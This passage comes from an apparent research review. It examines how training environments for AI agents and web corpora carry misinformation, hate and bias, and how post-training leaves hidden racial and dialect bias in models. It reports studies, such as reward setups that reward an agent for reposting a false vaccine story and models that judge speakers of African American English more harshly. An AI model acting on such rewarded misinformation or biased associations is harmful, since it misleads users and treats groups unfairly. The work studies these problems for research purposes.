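The two columns are identical because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the story is true. A looser check that only required story 57 to be on the Health board would also accept the repost with the note, but it would still reward the plain repost equally in both cases. Replacing the vaccine story with an attack on immigrants would not change the numbers either.

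The reward then alters the learner. Wang and colleagues use a common method that compares 16 attempts at the same task. Each attempt receives an advantage,

A = (R − R̄) / σ,

where R̄ is the average reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the learner reposts story 57 in 12 attempts and declines in the other four. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each repost has an advantage of about 0.58 and each refusal one of about −1.73. Each refusal is therefore discouraged three times as strongly as each repost is encouraged.

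If the learner reposted the story all 16 times, every reward would equal the average and the task would teach it nothing. The task pushes the learner towards reposting only if it sometimes refuses. Kar and colleagues discard groups in which every attempt has the same result, so they would keep this task for as long as the learner's results were mixed. VeriEnv's simpler method would have a similar effect, because it would keep the 12 reposts as training examples and discard the four refusals.

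A language model acting as judge could in principle detect the problem. In Agent World Model, code first compares the database before and after the attempt, and GPT-5 then judges the attempt using this comparison and the record of the agent's actions. But GPT-5 must choose among four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error and environment error. Only the first two earn a reward (1 and 0.1), and there is no verdict for a justified refusal.

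Wang and colleagues report one result relevant to this pressure. Their tasks include no cases where the agent should refuse, and an attempt ends with a penalty if the agent does not call a tool in the required format. Their eight-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on the part of the function-calling test that measures resistance to hallucination. They suspect the formatting reward caused the drop, because it always encourages tool use and penalises refusals. The evidence is weak, since the scores of the smaller and larger models barely changed, and the test did not involve misinformation.

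One fair objection to the example is that the user asked for the most popular story, and an assistant that follows a lawful instruction may be doing what its designer wants. People also repost things they disagree with. The learner will not necessarily come to believe that vaccines cause autism, but it does practise passing on a popular story without checking it. If the designer wants it to check first, someone has to record in the environment which stories are false and define a reference state that gives the learner credit for noticing them.

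### Isolation from the live web

Chae and colleagues run all their environments in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, with outside network access disabled. They also leave payment systems and personally identifiable information out of the toolkit that their checking programs use. These precautions matter because a learner makes many mistakes, and on a live site it might spam a forum, alter somebody's account or break the site's rules thousands of times before it improved. Resetting a copy of the site undoes any such damage.

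Other builders use isolation too. Kar and colleagues serve Weblica's sites from local machines and test their recordings with the network cut off. Xie and colleagues recommend isolated networks and sandboxes for released copies.

Isolation also fixes the content at the moment of copying, so later edits to the original page do not reach the copy. This gives some protection against data poisoning, but it also keeps out corrections. If a newspaper retracts a story the day after a generator records it, learners will keep encountering the retracted story until someone makes a new copy. Kar and colleagues list the lack of updates as a limitation of their recordings, though their concern is realism.

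If a model reposts the false vaccine story in a sandbox during training, no reader sees it, but the model will keep any habits it formed there when the developer later connects it to real sites. Chae and colleagues therefore recommend explicit safety evaluations before any real-world use. They also note that designers can write checking programs that enforce safety constraints. For the repost task, such a program would need information that the story was false.

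### Screening sites before using them

*Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson et al., 2025) tested a filter for harmful sites. Its system, InSTA, started with a million websites and used a language model to either propose a task for each one or mark it unsuitable. The model rejected 85%, leaving about 150,000.

Trabucco and colleagues tested the filter on 50 safe and 50 unsafe domains. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 97 correctly. Llama 3.1 70B classified 85 correctly, catching all 50 unsafe domains but also rejecting 15 safe ones. Human annotators were 75% accurate. The team argues that catching unsafe sites matters more than keeping safe ones, and considers Llama good enough.

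A perfect result on 50 unsafe domains is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 6%. A larger problem is that the models, like the human annotators, saw only each site's address. An address may reveal a pornography site or an openly racist one, but not that one thread on a general discussion site recommends antibiotics for colds, or that a respectable newspaper has misreported a study. The method is a reasonable way to discard the worst sites without reading their pages, and later systems may benefit from it, since Weblica takes its tasks from a later version of the same collection. But it does little to detect misinformation, and nothing to detect bias that appears only across many sites.

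### Why some learners may absorb little

Harmful web content has few ways to affect coding and tool-use environments with exact checks. When an agent has to change a flight booking, for example, the relevant dates, fare and airline rules were all generated by a model, and a program can compare the final booking with the reference. The records might still contain biased patterns, but when the request names the passenger and the flight, the agent can seldom get a higher reward by exploiting those patterns.

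Even when it trains on copied pages, an agent usually learns only from its own output, not from every word on the page as in pretraining. Wang and colleagues mask out what the environment showed the agent, so that only its actions count in the training calculation. Xie and colleagues likewise train only on the agent's final turn in each example. If the task is to buy a product, an abusive comment beside the listing therefore has no direct effect on what the agent learns.

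This protection ends when the learner has to use the text. If it must report a page's claim about a drug, or repost a story, the claim becomes part of its output and the reward applies to it. Such tasks are common in copies of real sites. In one batch of 6,172 WebAnything tasks, 77.8% were automatically labeled as involving information retrieval. Many of these presumably involve finding a price or a date, and nobody has counted how many involve a disputable claim.

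There is also evidence that training for web navigation doesn't require real pages. Besides its recordings, Weblica includes more than 2,500 artificial sites written by a coding agent. Kar and colleagues trained one model on the recordings and another on the artificial sites. The model trained on artificial sites did better on two of three tests on live websites (39.2% against 35.3%, and 33.5% against 30.2%) and slightly worse on the third, a shopping test (34.2% against 35.8%). A developer who only wants an agent to fill in forms and operate menus could therefore leave out most copied text with little loss in performance.

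Artificial sites still depend on the model that writes them. Kar and colleagues found that without a randomly chosen subject and visual style for each site, the sites converged on a narrow range of designs and content. The comparison also covers only navigation. A developer who hopes, as Clune does, that a system will learn about people and the world from the internet cannot replace the web's content so easily.

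### Missing measurements

The results reported for these systems measure whether agents complete tasks. A model could gain 13 percentage points on such a test and also become more likely to repeat a false claim, and the score would not show it. Chae, Wang, Kar, Xie and their colleagues do not report how many false, hateful or biased items their environments contain, or whether training changed how their models handle such material. It is unknown whether VeriEnv's copies contain the unsafe content that its designers warn about, or how much.

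Some of these measurements would take little work. Agent World Model's 1,000 environments contain about 129,000 sample records, and a short program could count how often each occupation appears with a man's or a woman's name. For WebAnything, reviewers could check the claims in a few hundred passages from the copies of news, health and discussion sites, then look for tasks whose answer keys depend on claims they found to be false.

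## Audits of web text and of the filters applied to it

Researchers have already counted hateful and other harmful items in web corpora. If a generator takes its seed pages from a corpus, those pages will include the corpus's faults. The counts are less informative when a language model trained on the corpus writes the environments, because they don't measure how much the model picked up.

### How a web corpus is made

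Most large web corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages saved by an automated program. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) put the text in each monthly snapshot at 200 to 300 terabytes. Developers extract the text from the page code, remove duplicates and filter what remains. If they left the duplicates in, a rumour copied to a thousand sites could appear in the corpus a thousand times.

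*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces how the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) was filtered from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. C4's makers removed lines that had fewer than three words or no closing punctuation. They also removed pages that had fewer than five sentences, pages that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, and pages that a language-detection program gave less than a 99% probability of being in English.

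The English part of the snapshot had 1.1 billion pages. All the rules except the word list cut it to 395 million pages, and the word list then removed another 30 million. The pages removed by the word list were 8% of those 395 million pages but held 21% of their text, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

Other developers start from examples of good text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then discarded web pages that looked too different from these examples. This filtering and the removal of duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

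### Hateful, sexual and misleading text

Luccioni and Viviano ran three hate speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from the late 2020 snapshot. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of the pages, and a simpler statistical model flagged 4.02%. A word list flagged 6.38% when a page had to contain at least three listed terms, and 17.78% when one was enough. Sexual terms from another list appeared on 2.36% of pages.

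In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus. Their instructions separated "toxic" pages, which promote something harmful, from "topical" pages, which only discuss it.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
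| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: all categories | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical: all categories | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The two filtered corpora have much less sexual material than raw Common Crawl, but slightly larger shares of hate and ideological harm. Mendu and colleagues note that filtering removes many shopping pages and leaves a larger share of news and pages about society. That shift would raise the share of political hatred even if its total amount fell.

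The older audit classed 4–6% of pages as hateful and the newer one 0.2%, mostly because they define hateful pages differently, though the snapshots also differ. The word list might flag a history of lynching because it contains three slurs, while GPT-4o should class it as topical. GPT-4o also misses many harmful pages. On 491 pages that two specialists had labelled, it found 61% of those that promoted hate or violence and 57% of those with toxic ideological content. Harmful pages were far more common in that test than on the web, so the error rates may not hold for the larger samples.

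Misinformation falls under "ideological harm", together with political radicalisation and pseudoscience. Misinformation and bias make up 46% of the toxic pages in that category, which suggests they account for roughly 0.3% of FineWeb. But the definition covers *malicious* health disinformation, so a page by someone who sincerely recommends antibiotics for a cold probably would not count. Neither team compared ordinary claims with the evidence, so the share of pages with plain factual errors could be much higher.

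In a random sample of 100,000 seed pages from FineWeb, about 300 would promote hate or violence and 600 would be ideologically toxic. Real generators do not sample at random, and one that selects educational passages would probably collect fewer of these pages. A generator that keeps the questions on which its learner is marked wrong could end up with a higher share of tasks based on such pages.

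### Image collections

Developers have trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on the LAION collections, which pair images from Common Crawl with the short descriptions that websites attach to them. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, 2021), an early audit of the 400 million pairs in LAION-400M, found depictions of rape, pornography, ethnic slurs and demeaning stereotypes.

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a larger dataset is cleaner. They ran a hate speech detector on 3.2 million image descriptions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from its two-billion-pair successor. It flagged 0.298% of the first sample and 0.344% of the second. The makers of the larger dataset had loosened their rule for how well an image must match its description, which may have let in worse pages. The detector is imprecise. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 out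 of 1 to a headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many people would call partisan and possibly false, but not hate speech.

LAION's makers also supplied a classifier that rates how sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe each image is. After Birhane and colleagues removed the images it rated unsafe, 0.24% of the captions of the remaining images were probably hateful. Some inoffensive images had captions describing sexual violence against women. A generator that turns captioned images into tasks would therefore need to screen the captions as well as the images.

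In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory announced that LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion image links, included child sexual abuse material. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that a check of only part of the collection found more than 1,000 such images. The researchers used hashing, which compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known images and so cannot detect abuse images that nobody has recorded before. The observatory urged everyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned (Fortune, 2023). By then the material was already in other people's datasets and models, a problem that environment builders also face when they reuse one another's recorded websites.

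*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined all of LAION-400M except images that had gone offline. Software detected about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to classify, and labelled their apparent gender and ethnicity. It labelled 42% as men and 35% as women. In images whose descriptions contained any of 63 crime-related words, people who appeared Middle Eastern were about three times as common as in the whole collection, people who appeared Black were about one and a half times as common, and people who appeared White were 22% less common. This pattern could arise even if no individual photograph of a suspect were false or hateful.

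Two people who checked 648 of the images agreed with each other about ethnicity only slightly more often than they agreed with the software. Small differences between groups are therefore unreliable, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

### Missing languages and regions

Dodge and colleagues checked where 175,000 of C4's pages were hosted and found that 51.3% were in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, 34 were hosted in India, one in the Philippines and fewer than one each in Pakistan and Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting location is an imperfect guide to where a page was written, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

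A dialect classifier labeled 97.8% of C4's pages as White-aligned American English, 0.07% as African American English and 0.09% as Hispanic-aligned English. The most represented website in C4 is Google's patent database, which includes machine translations of foreign patents.

Luccioni and Viviano add that the web over-represents younger English speakers from rich countries, and that anonymity encourages abuse that people would avoid in person. A generator that copied conversations from such a corpus would make people seem more American, and perhaps ruder, than they are. Choosing better reference texts does not fully solve this. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* argues that treating any corpus as the standard of quality expresses an ideology about language. If Wikipedia is the standard, for instance, a filter may rate a sound explanation of vaccination as poor text because it is written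 in a colloquial dialect.

Most of these audits cover only English. Abuse may be more or less common in other languages, and the tools for finding it there are often weaker.

### What filters take out

C4's word list was meant to remove obscene and hateful pages, but when Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

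The word list removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned. The dialect classifier was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some informal pages containing swear words as dialect. The removal rates also imply that African American English made up only about 0.11% of pages before the list was applied, so the list worsened a severe shortage that mostly existed already.

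Stranisci and Hardmeier (*What Are They Filtering Out?*, 2025) compared seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They searched for sentences naming people in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of the difference came from the filter working as intended, since the most common occupation among the removed Western women was pornographic actor. The other word list and the three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group.

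Filters that look for "high quality" text did badly against abuse. One that used Wikipedia as its standard kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, so deleting the same share of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged ones. Luccioni and Viviano had found something similar when they ranked pages by how well a language model trained on good text could predict them. Heavy sexual vocabulary almost vanished from the most predictable third of pages, but their neural detector flagged 5.77% of those pages for hate, slightly more than in the whole sample. This kind of ranking can miss well-edited racist text because it reads much like other well-edited prose.

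### An audit of four filters and three guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) tested both filters and guardrails, models that check a deployed system's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as unsafe. The team took sentences from 102,727 English documents in a Common Crawl snapshot and used lists of terms and names to find references to gender and world region.

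Two of the four filters were word lists. The Shutterstock list, which was also used for C4, consists mainly of sexual vocabulary, and Hatebase mainly of racist and misogynist slurs. The other two were classifiers, one from the Dolma corpus and the other HateBERT, which was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Llama Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba and the academic model MD-Judge.

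At least one filter flagged each of 72,659 sentences. For each group, the table shows the share of flagged sentences about that group that each system marked for removal.

| System | Transgender mentions | Cisgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Hatebase list | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Dolma classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 38.1% | 21.5% |
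| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% |

Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often because its slurs target other groups. The Shutterstock list flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men (61.4% against 47.3%), as did all three guardrails. The largest gap was in Llama Guard's results, which flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central America and 26.2% of those that mentioned other regions. Hatebase flagged 0.2% of the Central America sentences. Llama Guard's rate might be so high because many of these sentences came from near-identical pages, such as advertisements.

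These percentages leave out every sentence that no filter flagged, so they are easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 1,000 about cisgender people, and that at least one filter flags 50 of the former and 100 of the latter. At the rates in the table, the Shutterstock list would remove about 38 sentences about transgender people and 49 about cisgender people. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters erase transgender people disproportionately, which may well be true, but their figures don't establish it. Dodge and colleagues have firmer evidence for dialects because they compared the corpus before and after filtering.

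The audit also looked for harm that the filters had missed. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, MD-Judge classified 2,948 as toxic or demeaning to a group, and Llama Guard found many that might expose private information. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters often miss explicit hate speech. This is plausible for word lists, since a writer can call for a minority's expulsion without using a slur. But the count of 2,948 depends on MD-Judge's classifications, and human readers disagreed with most of what the guardrails flagged.

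Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence describing how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, and one student wanted to keep the sentence for people with the condition. The students' reasons for removing sentences included the sexualisation of sex workers (41 sentences), soft encouragement of risky behaviour (35) and hate speech (14).

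The 88.5% figure does not estimate how often filters are wrong across the web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. This probably left out clear cases of abuse and raised the figure. The two students cannot represent the range of people who use language models, and they gave the same verdict only 85% of the time. A sentence that looks harmless alone may also look abusive in its original paragraph.

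The students did not check facts either. One sentence they wanted to keep alleged that the Democratic Party was using asylum to bring in huge numbers of foreigners as voters. The recorded reason was that removing it would lose a political point of view. Letting a model read that claim is reasonable, since people do make it, but a generator that turned it into a question with a "correct" answer would reward its learner for repeating the allegation.

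### Removing abuse without removing its victims

Suppose a nurse posts about a patient who shouted a racial slur at her, and another site publishes a polite essay arguing that her ethnic group is naturally less intelligent. A filter that removes pages containing listed words would delete the nurse's post and keep the essay. If the developer drops the filter, both stay, along with pages that use the slur to abuse people. A generator working from the filtered pages could write hospital simulations in which nobody from a minority ever describes being abused, and a learner trained in them would get no practice in responding to someone who does.

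This is partly because the filters are crude. Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer, a classifier that reads up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at once and classifies a page as promoting a harm or only discussing it. It found 81% of toxic pages overall but only 44% of those involving hate and violence, and 41% of the pages it flagged in that category were false alarms. Its false alarms were mostly pages that reported an incident without endorsing it, like the nurse's account. GPT-4o supplied the reference answers for this test, so HarmFormer may also reproduce some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

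Another approach filters out unwanted words and leaves the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked each medical token in the training text. In one version, called loss masking, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared the results with those from removing whole documents.

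Filtering individual tokens could suppress medical knowledge as much as removing whole documents, with less damage to knowledge of biology. Replacing tokens left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30.

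This method could mask the slur and keep the nurse's account, but Rathi and Radford did not test it on hateful text. Medical vocabulary is fairly distinctive, whereas the courteous essay may not contain a single objectionable word. Falsehoods are even harder to filter this way, because "antibiotics", "cure" and "colds" are all harmless words, and deleting any of them would also damage the sentence that says antibiotics do *not* cure colds. Loss masking also works only while a model trains on the text. A generator that uses the same page as a seed can still read the masked words and build a task around them.

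Dodge and colleagues ask corpus builders to document where the pages came from, what the text contains and what the filters removed. With such records, a developer who found that a set of simulated clinics had no gay patients could check whether a word list had removed pages about gay people. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index for searching FineWeb for problematic content, which could help document what the text contains. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish their word lists, report how often each list flags each group, and consult the people affected.

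Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones disclosed less about filtering than those from a few years earlier. In some reports, such as Mixtral's, they found no mention of filtering harmful content from the training data. A developer who uses such a model to write environments cannot tell from its report whose writing was left out of its training data.

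### From counts to learned associations

An audit counts how often something appears in a corpus, but a model does not necessarily learn it in proportion to that count. If a million pages recommend antibiotics for colds, a model might learn the false claim that they work, or it might learn that many people believe they do.

Dodge and colleagues compared sentiment in C4 with the answers of a model trained on it. Of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". When researchers asked the model questions it had no information to answer, such as which of two women was a bad driver, its answers favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arabs. Dodge and colleagues note that this match does not prove the text caused the bias. The gap in sentiment was smaller in C4's articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from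 Al Jazeera, so a developer's choice of sources can change this kind of association.

Girrbach and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for thousands of words. For each word, such as "sailor" or "client", they took the LAION-400M images that had the word in their description and showed people of only one gender, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how strongly CLIP, a model that matches images with text, associated the word with women or men. Depending on the test images, the imbalance in the data accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias from word to word. The figure was about 64% for Stable Diffusion, a model trained on related data.

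For gender, counting is a good but incomplete guide to what an image model will learn. Girrbach and colleagues could not reach a conclusion about ethnicity, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. The same method could be tried on the sample records in generated environments, which are far fewer.

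## Tests of what trained models pick up: social bias and common falsehoods

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) did something similar for text in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, nine years before Girrbach and colleagues compared image captions with a model's associations. They studied a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector) based on the words that tend to appear near it. Their embedding was trained on 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl and used 300 numbers for each word.

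### The word-embedding association test

Psychologists measure associations with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words with two keys. If someone sorts faster when women's names share a key with family words than when they share one with career words, the test counts this as an association between women and family. An embedding has no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues used the angle between vectors. The cosine of the angle is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, the association is

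s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The test then compares two sets of target words, X and Y:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of s across all the target words. The effect size d is 0 when the two sets do not differ, and it cannot exceed 2.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, A contains just "he", at (1, 0), and B contains just "she", at (0, 1). All the numbers in this example are invented.

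| Word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| mechanic | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| teacher | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

If X is "engineer" and "mechanic" and Y is "teacher" and "nurse", the averages are 0.44 and −0.44. The difference is 0.88 and σ is about 0.50, so d is about 1.76. That is a large effect, but four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, so chance alone would produce this split one time in six. Sixteen words can be split into two labelled sets of eight in 12,870 ways, so a strong result is much less likely to occur by chance.

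In the real embedding, flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were (d = 1.50), and European American names were more closely associated with pleasant words than African American names were (d = 1.41). Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (d = 1.81). The tests also gave significant results on a second embedding, built from news articles, so the associations were not limited to cruder web text. These effect sizes cannot be compared with those from human tests, because they describe variation among words rather than among people.

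### Accurate associations and unfair ones

Caliskan and colleagues also checked the embedding against official statistics. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a word's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in the United States in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

This is good evidence for treating the web as a source of facts, because the embedding ordered the jobs much as a labour survey would, without being given one. But a correlation doesn't show whether a model exaggerates the differences between jobs. If women hold 20%, 50% and 80% of the posts in three occupations and a model estimates 5%, 50% and 95%, the correlation is still 1. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites research that found such exaggeration in image-labelling models,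 which showed more gender bias than the pictures they had learned from.

No such statistic supports the result for names by race, because no survey could show that one group's names are more unpleasant than another's. The embedding matches only how people write. Caliskan and colleagues point out that a simple program that used these vectors to rate film reviews would give a sentence a lower score if an African American name replaced a European American one. An environment that used this program as its verifier would give a learner a lower reward for the version with the African American name.

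Even an accurate statistic can be an unfair basis for treating a person, as with the male applicants for nursing jobs, but a designer can build an environment where the unfair guess doesn't help. Suppose a learner in a simulated hospital must hand a message to the nurse, and the two people in the room are a man and a woman. If nine in ten simulated nurses are women, the learner can do well by always choosing the woman. Making half of them men is less realistic but better for learning, because that guess is then no better than chance and the learner has to read the name badges.

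Narayanan, who co-wrote the embedding study, draws a similar conclusion in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*. He would "treat biases as part of the language" rather than try to remove them, and have designers decide explicitly which ones a system may act on.

### Reporting bias

Text can also mislead when every sentence in it is true, because people seldom write down what everyone knows and often write about what surprises them. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between text and the world *reporting bias*. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites two examples from 2013 work by Gordon and Van Durme: web pages may rarely mention that grass is green, and news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles probably crash more often. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found the same pattern in a large text corpus,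 where writers were less likely to mention an object's colour if it has one typical colour than if it comes in several.

Reporting bias makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones than to recognise impossible ones. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), impossible events hardly ever appear in text, so models correctly treat them as improbable. But text under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones. A generator that writes a simulated city from news stories would probably follow the laws of physics but get the crime rate badly wrong.

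Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerated reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, overcame some kinds of it when asked for the typical colours of objects. Colour is an easy case, since a few plain statements that bananas are yellow are enough to correct any number of remarks about green ones. One plain statement does much less to correct a model's estimate of how often burglaries happen, because frequency is a matter of degree.

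The embedding probably matched employment figures so well, even if writers leave out the ordinary, because English pronouns reveal a person's sex whether or not it is worth remarking on. Sentences like "the plumber forgot his tools" reflect the fact that plumbers are usually men, even when the writer isn't trying to report it.

### Dialect prejudice

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without mentioning race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into a sentence such as *A person who says this tends to be*, and compared the probabilities each model gave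 to adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". A second set of 2,000 unpaired tweets in each variety gave similar results.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its five strongest associations were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. When they gave it only text in the dialect, the associations were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. Across the models, the adjectives for the dialect were less favourable than those white American students chose for African Americans in the 1930s, which were the most negative human stereotypes such studies have recorded.

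The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the prompt described the defendant as a murderer, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court would decide a case this way, so the figures show the direction of the models' bias, not how often they would harm a real defendant. The team also tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

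Post-training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the better-rated ones, changed only the open stereotypes. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3, which lacked this training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had it. For the dialect it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be chance. Hofmann and colleagues write that feedback can widen the gap between open and covert prejudice. The gap did widen here, because the open stereotypes improved while the covert ones stayed about the same. The two models are also separate releases and may differ in other ways.

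The people and models that score answers may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which stand in for human raters during post-training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often gave them lower scores. An environment that uses a similar model as its verifier could teach a learner to avoid the dialect or steer users away from it.

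Language models show stronger dialect bias when they compare texts side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) used tweets with the same intent in both dialects. Models judged the dialects more differently when they saw the tweets together than when they saw them one at a time, and the gap grew further when the prompt named the dialects. Extra training to treat the dialects alike reduced the bias for some traits when the model judged one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons. An environment about ranking job applicants would probably present applicants side by side.

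### What post-training changes

GPT-4 was close to unbiased on ordinary tests. When a question gave too little information to tell which of two people had been lazy, for example, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the Implicit Association Test for models that are open to prompting but whose internals few people can inspect. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is the share of home-related words given to Julia, plus the share of work-related words given to Ben, minus 1. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.29. Random answers score 0 on average, and completely stereotyped answers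 score 1.

All eight models in the study had been through post-training, and on average they showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. For example, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. It also made matching choices in more realistic tasks. After inventing profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, it tended to suggest that she lead a workshop on weddings and he lead one on management. When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory choice were 2.7 times as high. However, GPT-4 did the word association and made the choice in a single prompt, and the two tasks had matching content, so the first answer may have influenced the second.

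Bai and colleagues then had GPT-4 moderate its own responses, and it largely failed to detect the bias. Several generators use a language model to review environments written by a language model. Given this result, there is little reason to expect that review to flag a pattern in which characters named Julia always organise the party.

OpenAI has not released a version of GPT-4 without post-training, so Bai and colleagues could not measure what that training had changed. Meta publishes Llama 3 70B both before and after post-training, so *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) could compare how often each version linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons.

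| Test | Before post-training | After post-training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with an openly stated link | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Makes the link in a word-matching task | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training seems to have removed the open bias and made the hidden bias worse. But when the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model made the biased match only 38.5% of the time, less than chance. When they stated that the words were colours, it did so 93.6% of the time, almost the same as in the original test. Sun and colleagues infer that the trained model reads an ambiguous "black" as a colour, and so does not apply whatever it learned about avoiding racism. In a smaller Llama model, they inserted internal activity recorded while the model processed the phrase "Race: black and white", and biased matches fell from 97.3%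 to 71.2%.

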